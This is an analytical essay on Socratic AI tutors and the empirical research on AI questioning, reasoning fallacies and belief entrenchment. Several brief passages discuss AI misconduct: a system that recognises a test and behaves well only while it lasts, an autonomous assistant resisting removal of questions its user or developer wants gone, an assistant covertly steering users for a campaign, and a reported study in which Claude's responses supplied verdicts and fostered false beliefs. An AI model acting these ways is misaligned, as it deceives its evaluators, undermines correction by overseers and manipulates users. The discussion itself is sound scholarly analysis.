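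Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020. Lara's expanded version, SocrAI, takes no position on what is right. It tests whether the user's beliefs fit the facts, use clear concepts and follow logically, and whether the user can imagine how other people see the matter. Lara admits that this may be unpleasant. In Plato's early dialogues, the people Socrates questions often become hostile. Lara expects more cooperation if users see the assistant as a midwife that helps them bring out their own ideas and has no doctrine to teach.

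Most of Lara and Deckers's questions, such as "What do you mean with this word?", would suit any moral topic, whereas an inquiry complex contains questions about one particular subject. Koralus's assistant could therefore raise considerations the user would never have thought of, but whoever compiles the questions also has more room to steer the user. General questions can steer too. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, quote another of Lara and Deckers's examples, "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", which is a judgment phrased as a question.

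Landes and colleagues support the Socratic approach but argue that asking questions doesn't by itself stop people from deferring to a machine. Asking diners whether they are *sure* they want steak instead of vegan pizza can amount to telling them that steak is wrong, while a plain statement can get people thinking if they treat it as something to argue with. The effect depends on the user's attitude to the system, which is hard to get right. A biologist might laugh when a colleague who always jokes about her statistics asks whether she ran the right tests, but check when a colleague with extensive training in statistics asks the same thing. An assistant needs enough standing for people to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they look for the answer its questions seem to suggest.

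A community expects serious people to have faced the questions in an inquiry complex, which gives users a reason to answer them. Users may also guess from this expectation which answer the community prefers, and some will adopt that answer to look serious. Koralus does not discuss this risk, which a human tutor can reduce by hiding their own view.

Some supporters of Socratic assistants accept that these assistants nudge their users. Lara and Rodríguez-López speak of "Socratic nudges". According to Landes and colleagues, these could be judged by how much they improve the way the user argues. Lara and del Valle concede that no standard of good deliberation is free of values. They respond that the system is built only on a view of how people should form their preferences (by examining them, checking them against evidence and comparing alternatives) and leaves open which preferences people should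 have.

Their own example shows how hard it is to keep these apart. A user asks for a film, and the system lists preferences it has inferred, including that "philosophically rich films take precedence over easy entertainment". When the user mentions also liking action and striking visuals, the system adds this to the list, points out a tension with the first preference and invites a ranking. The user puts philosophy first. The system never said which taste was better, but before the user ranked them it had called entertainment "easy" and presented the two tastes as rivals, although plenty of films offer both.

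### Competing sets of questions

Koralus could answer that a nudge steers people toward an outcome the designer has chosen, whereas the tutor succeeds whatever the student concludes. Users can also see a question, so they can object to it or ask why it matters, which is an advantage over a default that nobody notices. This advantage doesn't extend to questions the assistant leaves out, because users never see them.

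Koralus's best reply to those objections lies in the design features. If many communities publish inquiry complexes and users choose among them, no single group decides what everyone must consider. Someone who found Mill's questions one-sided could add the public-health set. Published lists would also ease a problem he raised with personalized nudges, which is that people can't debate what they don't experience together. Two users may have quite different conversations with their assistants, but they could still compare the lists their assistants used.

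The weakness of this reply is that people may join communities that never ask the awkward questions. Koralus wants assistants to draw on the communities that a user "wishes to join", and many people would rather join those that agree with them. Lara and del Valle distinguish epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which helps show how far competition could help. In an epistemic bubble, people don't come across opposing views. A rival set of questions could fix that if they tried it. In an echo chamber, people hear opposing views but have learned to dismiss them. Such a community could put the awkward question on its list along with background material that explains it away, so its members would answer easily and the assistant would record progress toward equilibrium.

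If Koralus replied that such a group is not a community of truth-seekers, someone would have to decide which groups are. Members of an echo chamber will approve their own if users decide, while a company or public agency making the decision would gain the kind of central control he designed the assistant to avoid. As a compromise, which Koralus does not propose, each inquiry complex could include a few questions written by the community's strongest critics, which users could remove. Including these questions by default would be a nudge, but people who want their views to survive questioning would find it hard to reject.

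## Whether AI systems can question people in search of truth

Someone who doesn't care about the truth can still make use of fair questions. Plato contrasted philosophers with sophists, who taught the art of persuasion. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture* of January 2026, Koralus said that sophists also raise questions and point out objections, and that no fixed sequence of questions shows that someone is a philosopher. He thinks only the aim of the conversation distinguishes the two.

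### Why the assistant might need aims of its own

Two assistants may have the same conversation with a user, word for word, while pursuing different aims. For example, a user wants to ban false medical claims during an epidemic, and both assistants ask how quickly a rumor can empty a vaccination clinic. One is trying to find out whether the user's view holds up. The other works for a group that campaigns for the ban, and would have asked something else if it had expected this question to weaken the user's support.

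Koralus concludes that the assistant must itself seek the truth. To support someone's search for equilibrium, a questioner must also aim at equilibrium, relative to questions they both treat as relevant. The assistant therefore needs enough independence to have its own basis for helping, which makes it an "epistemic agent", roughly a system that forms and tests its own judgments. In the keynote he added that nobody can seek the truth without significant autonomy, and asked, without answering, whether AI systems need some autonomy if people are to keep their own.

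Koralus's step from aims to agency is open to doubt. On his account, people can own a change of view that comes from seeing the rain, which has no aims. He writes that the key is whether an input in fact helps a person seek equilibrium, and a well-made tool might do that without judgment of its own. He could reply, though he doesn't, that an assistant has to choose each question in light of the last answer, and that if the search for truth doesn't guide that choice, something else will, such as the goal of keeping the user engaged. This is a good reason to give the assistant the right aim, but it doesn't show that the assistant also needs autonomy.

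### Checking the aim and keeping control

If no sequence of questions reveals the questioner's aim, nobody can confirm that aim from a transcript. The campaign's assistant differs from the honest one only in what it would have asked if the user had answered differently. That is hard to find out about a human tutor, but testers could run the same software on many simulated users, some for the ban and some against it, and see whether it presses both sides equally hard. Koralus does not propose such a test. A system that recognized the test could behave well only while it lasted. A predictable result also would not prove sophistry, since a tutor who brings up the stopped watch can guess how most students will respond.

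More autonomy could also make an assistant harder to correct when it asks the wrong questions. If it judges for itself which questions matter, it might keep asking ones that its user or developer wants to remove. Koralus also wants users to control the assistant's setup, so in such a conflict either the user's control or the assistant's judgment would have to give way. He does not discuss oversight in the keynote, and this objection is an inference from his two demands.

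He could answer that independent judgment doesn't require freedom to act. An assistant could disagree with its owner about the evidence without being able to change its own settings or contact anyone else. These restrictions would limit what it could do, but it could still influence its user through the questions it chose to ask.

Koralus also said in the keynote that logic, probability theory and neuroscience don't really explain what current AI systems can do, so researchers have to start by observing the systems. He and his colleagues had already begun to test how language models reason.

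### Human fallacies in language models

An assistant that makes the same mistakes as its user is unlikely to ask the question that would expose them. In 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 61 problems based on *Reason and Inquiry*. The problems covered logic, probability and choice, and included the card fallacy and the magazine subscription problem. Each model received every problem in two forms, in separate conversations. One form asked what, if anything, follows, and the other gave the conclusion that the erotetic theory predicts people will draw and asked whether it follows.

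| Response | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Produced a human-like fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Accepted a human-like fallacy when asked about it | 18% | 23% | 20% |

GPT-4 produced significantly more human-like fallacies than GPT-3, and nearly all of the increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica suggest that a model could learn bad reasoning even from good text, because the erotetic theory traces good and bad reasoning to the same habit of settling questions directly. The percentages are rough, since the test was small and drew on the main examples in the book that presents the theory. The scoring also favored GPT-3 because it credited correct answers even when the explanations were nonsense, as GPT-3's often were.

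GPT-4 committed significantly more fallacies when producing a conclusion than when judging one. This is mildly encouraging for a Socratic assistant, which would spend much of its time testing conclusions the user has already reached.

In a larger study two years later, *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) generated 383 problems on which the erotetic theory predicts a mistake. They used PyETR, open-source software that calculates which conclusions the theory predicts people will draw from a set of premises. They set the problems in unfamiliar stories so that models could not rely on remembered examples. In one story, an alchemist lists what is known about "cosmic dust" and "vital mercury" and asks what follows, adding that perhaps nothing does.

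The researchers gave the problems to 38 models and measured each model's general strength by its score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. In stronger models, a larger share of the wrong answers matched the fallacies that the theory predicts for people (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). Stronger and weaker models were right about equally often, 41% of the time on average.

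Richardson and colleagues overstated this result in the first version of the paper. They wrote in the introduction that models become significantly more likely to commit human-like errors as they improve, but the correlation concerns only the mix of errors among wrong answers. In the revised version, they report no significant link between a model's strength and the overall proportion of fallacies it commits. They also say that the overlap with human errors does not by itself imply that models and people share internal processes. They left the correlation unchanged but retitled the paper *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*.

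Reversing the order of the premises, which reduces the card fallacy in people, also reduced fallacies in the models. The reversal turned 20% to 88% of the fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was significant for 27 of the 38 models. An assistant built on one of these models might detect or miss a gap in a user's reasoning depending on which fact the user mentioned first.

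The latest models in the two studies date from spring 2025, and newer models may do much better on such problems. An assistant that works from an inquiry complex would also depend less on its own reasoning, because a community would already have listed many of the questions that people tend to miss.

### The Martingale Score

A system can reason without fallacies and still stick to its first opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this that works even when nobody knows the right answer. The paper cites Koralus on truth-seeking AI and received funding from the Cosmos Institute, which counts it among the work of its fellows. Many of those fellows were based at HAI Lab.

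The test relies on the principle that a rational reasoner's starting belief should not predict which way they will change their mind. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely but expects to say 80% after thinking it over, they already have reason to say 80%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value always equals its present value.

Let b be a model's starting belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and Δb the change in that belief as the model reasons. For a rational reasoner, the average Δb should be zero whatever the value of b. He and colleagues collect many pairs of these numbers and fit a straight line:

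Δb = M × b + c

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that the more strongly a model believes a claim at the start, the more its reasoning tends to raise that belief. The researchers call this belief entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. A separate AI model rated how strongly the reasoning expressed belief in the claim at each step. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject.

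The average score was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for conference papers and 0.10 for contested opinions. These scores apply to each step of reasoning. If a model starts out 80% confident in one claim and 30% confident in another, a score of 0.10 means that a single step tends to widen the gap by five percentage points. Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. In forecasting, the more entrenched setups also predicted less accurately.

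He and colleagues also had models debate copies of themselves. The models then showed no significant entrenchment in any of the forecasting setups, but they did in 11 of the 18 setups that used conference papers. Debate may therefore help with some subjects but not others.

Entrenchment was worst on contested opinions, where people might most want a Socratic partner, so these models were poorly suited to the role Koralus has in mind. A good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model that never changed its position would score exactly zero. The test also examines how a model reasons alone, and a model could reason well alone but question people badly. Still, the test can detect a bias across many answers that would be hard to identify in any one of them. Checking an assistant's aim would require that kind of evidence.

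### Evidence from people

Koralus cites one experiment on people as an early sign that AI systems can change views on a wide range of issues while supporting autonomy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues tested a system that argued against conspiracy theories its users believed. The conversations weakened those beliefs, but the researchers had chosen the direction of change in advance, which Koralus's philosophy tutor would not do. The ability to shift firmly held beliefs would be as useful for persuading people regardless of the truth as for helping them seek it.

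Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, tested something closer to open inquiry. Their system, CASELy, gives students a realistic scenario from university life and then asks questions based only on what they wrote, without offering advice. The three students who had this dialogue gave their experience an average score of 1.50, and the one student who went without it gave a score of 0, but the groups are so small that the comparison means very little. One student appreciated that the system finished by saying it respected their decision. Hassan and colleagues present the results as evidence about appropriate trust, but their questionnaire and interviews mainly measured student satisfaction. They did not test whether anyone reasoned better or relied on the system to the right degree.

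Satisfaction can even be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The classifiers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

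In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Many people had asked Claude for verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or what message to send a partner, and Claude had supplied them.

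The analysis mostly measures the potential for harm and does not compare Claude with a Socratic assistant. It gives some support to the worry that competition would reward assistants that ask little of their users. Training might not fix this. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model that developers use to score answers during training, using 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest changed little about how often responses took over that judgment.

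The best evidence about skill comes from schools. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) had 270 secondary-school students, in three groups of 90, consider how a community should respond to climate change. One group worked with an AI system that asked Socratic questions, pressed for evidence and refused to make the decision. The second did the same investigation with a teacher's help and printed questions that matched the AI system's as closely as possible. The third had ordinary lessons on the same material. Students individually completed worksheets before and after, which raters scored from 7 to 28 on steps such as comparing options and planning how to monitor the results.

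| Group | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from an AI system | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Printed questions and teacher | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

The AI group did better than the group with printed questions by 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate to large difference. The group with printed questions did better than the group with ordinary lessons by 1.18 standard deviations, so much of the benefit seems to come from the inquiry rather than the AI system. In the AI group, students who more often checked the system's claims against their sources improved more, but keener students may both check more and learn more.

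The result calls for caution because the second test came soon after the lessons and Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between teachers or classes could explain part of it. None of the 1,890 pairs of ratings showed a decline, which is surprising for scores that depend on human judgment. Gousopoulos does not mention hiding from the raters which worksheets came second, and raters who knew might have expected improvement.

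Even taken at face value, the scores measure only how well students work through a decision. A student could compare the options carefully and still change their mind when asked another good question. None of these studies tested whether students' choices held up under further questioning, so none measured erotetic equilibrium.

The user's aim matters too, since Koralus describes philosophy as a joint search for truth. Oxford's Design Bioethics Laboratory has built Consider, an AI tool for discussing moral disagreements that people are afraid to raise with others. Users state an opinion, choose how disagreeable the AI should be, and argue with it for ten minutes while it takes the other side. They then get feedback on their moral beliefs and on where they and the AI agreed. The team held a seminar on it with 16 experts in philosophy, computer science, political science and psychology. According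 to the Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more*, even the experts instinctively tried to win the argument instead of using the tool to reflect.

This is an informal observation, and a tool that always takes the opposing side may encourage users to try to win the argument. An assistant that asked questions without taking sides might do this less. But a user who treats its questions as attacks could get better at defending a view without ever considering whether to give it up.
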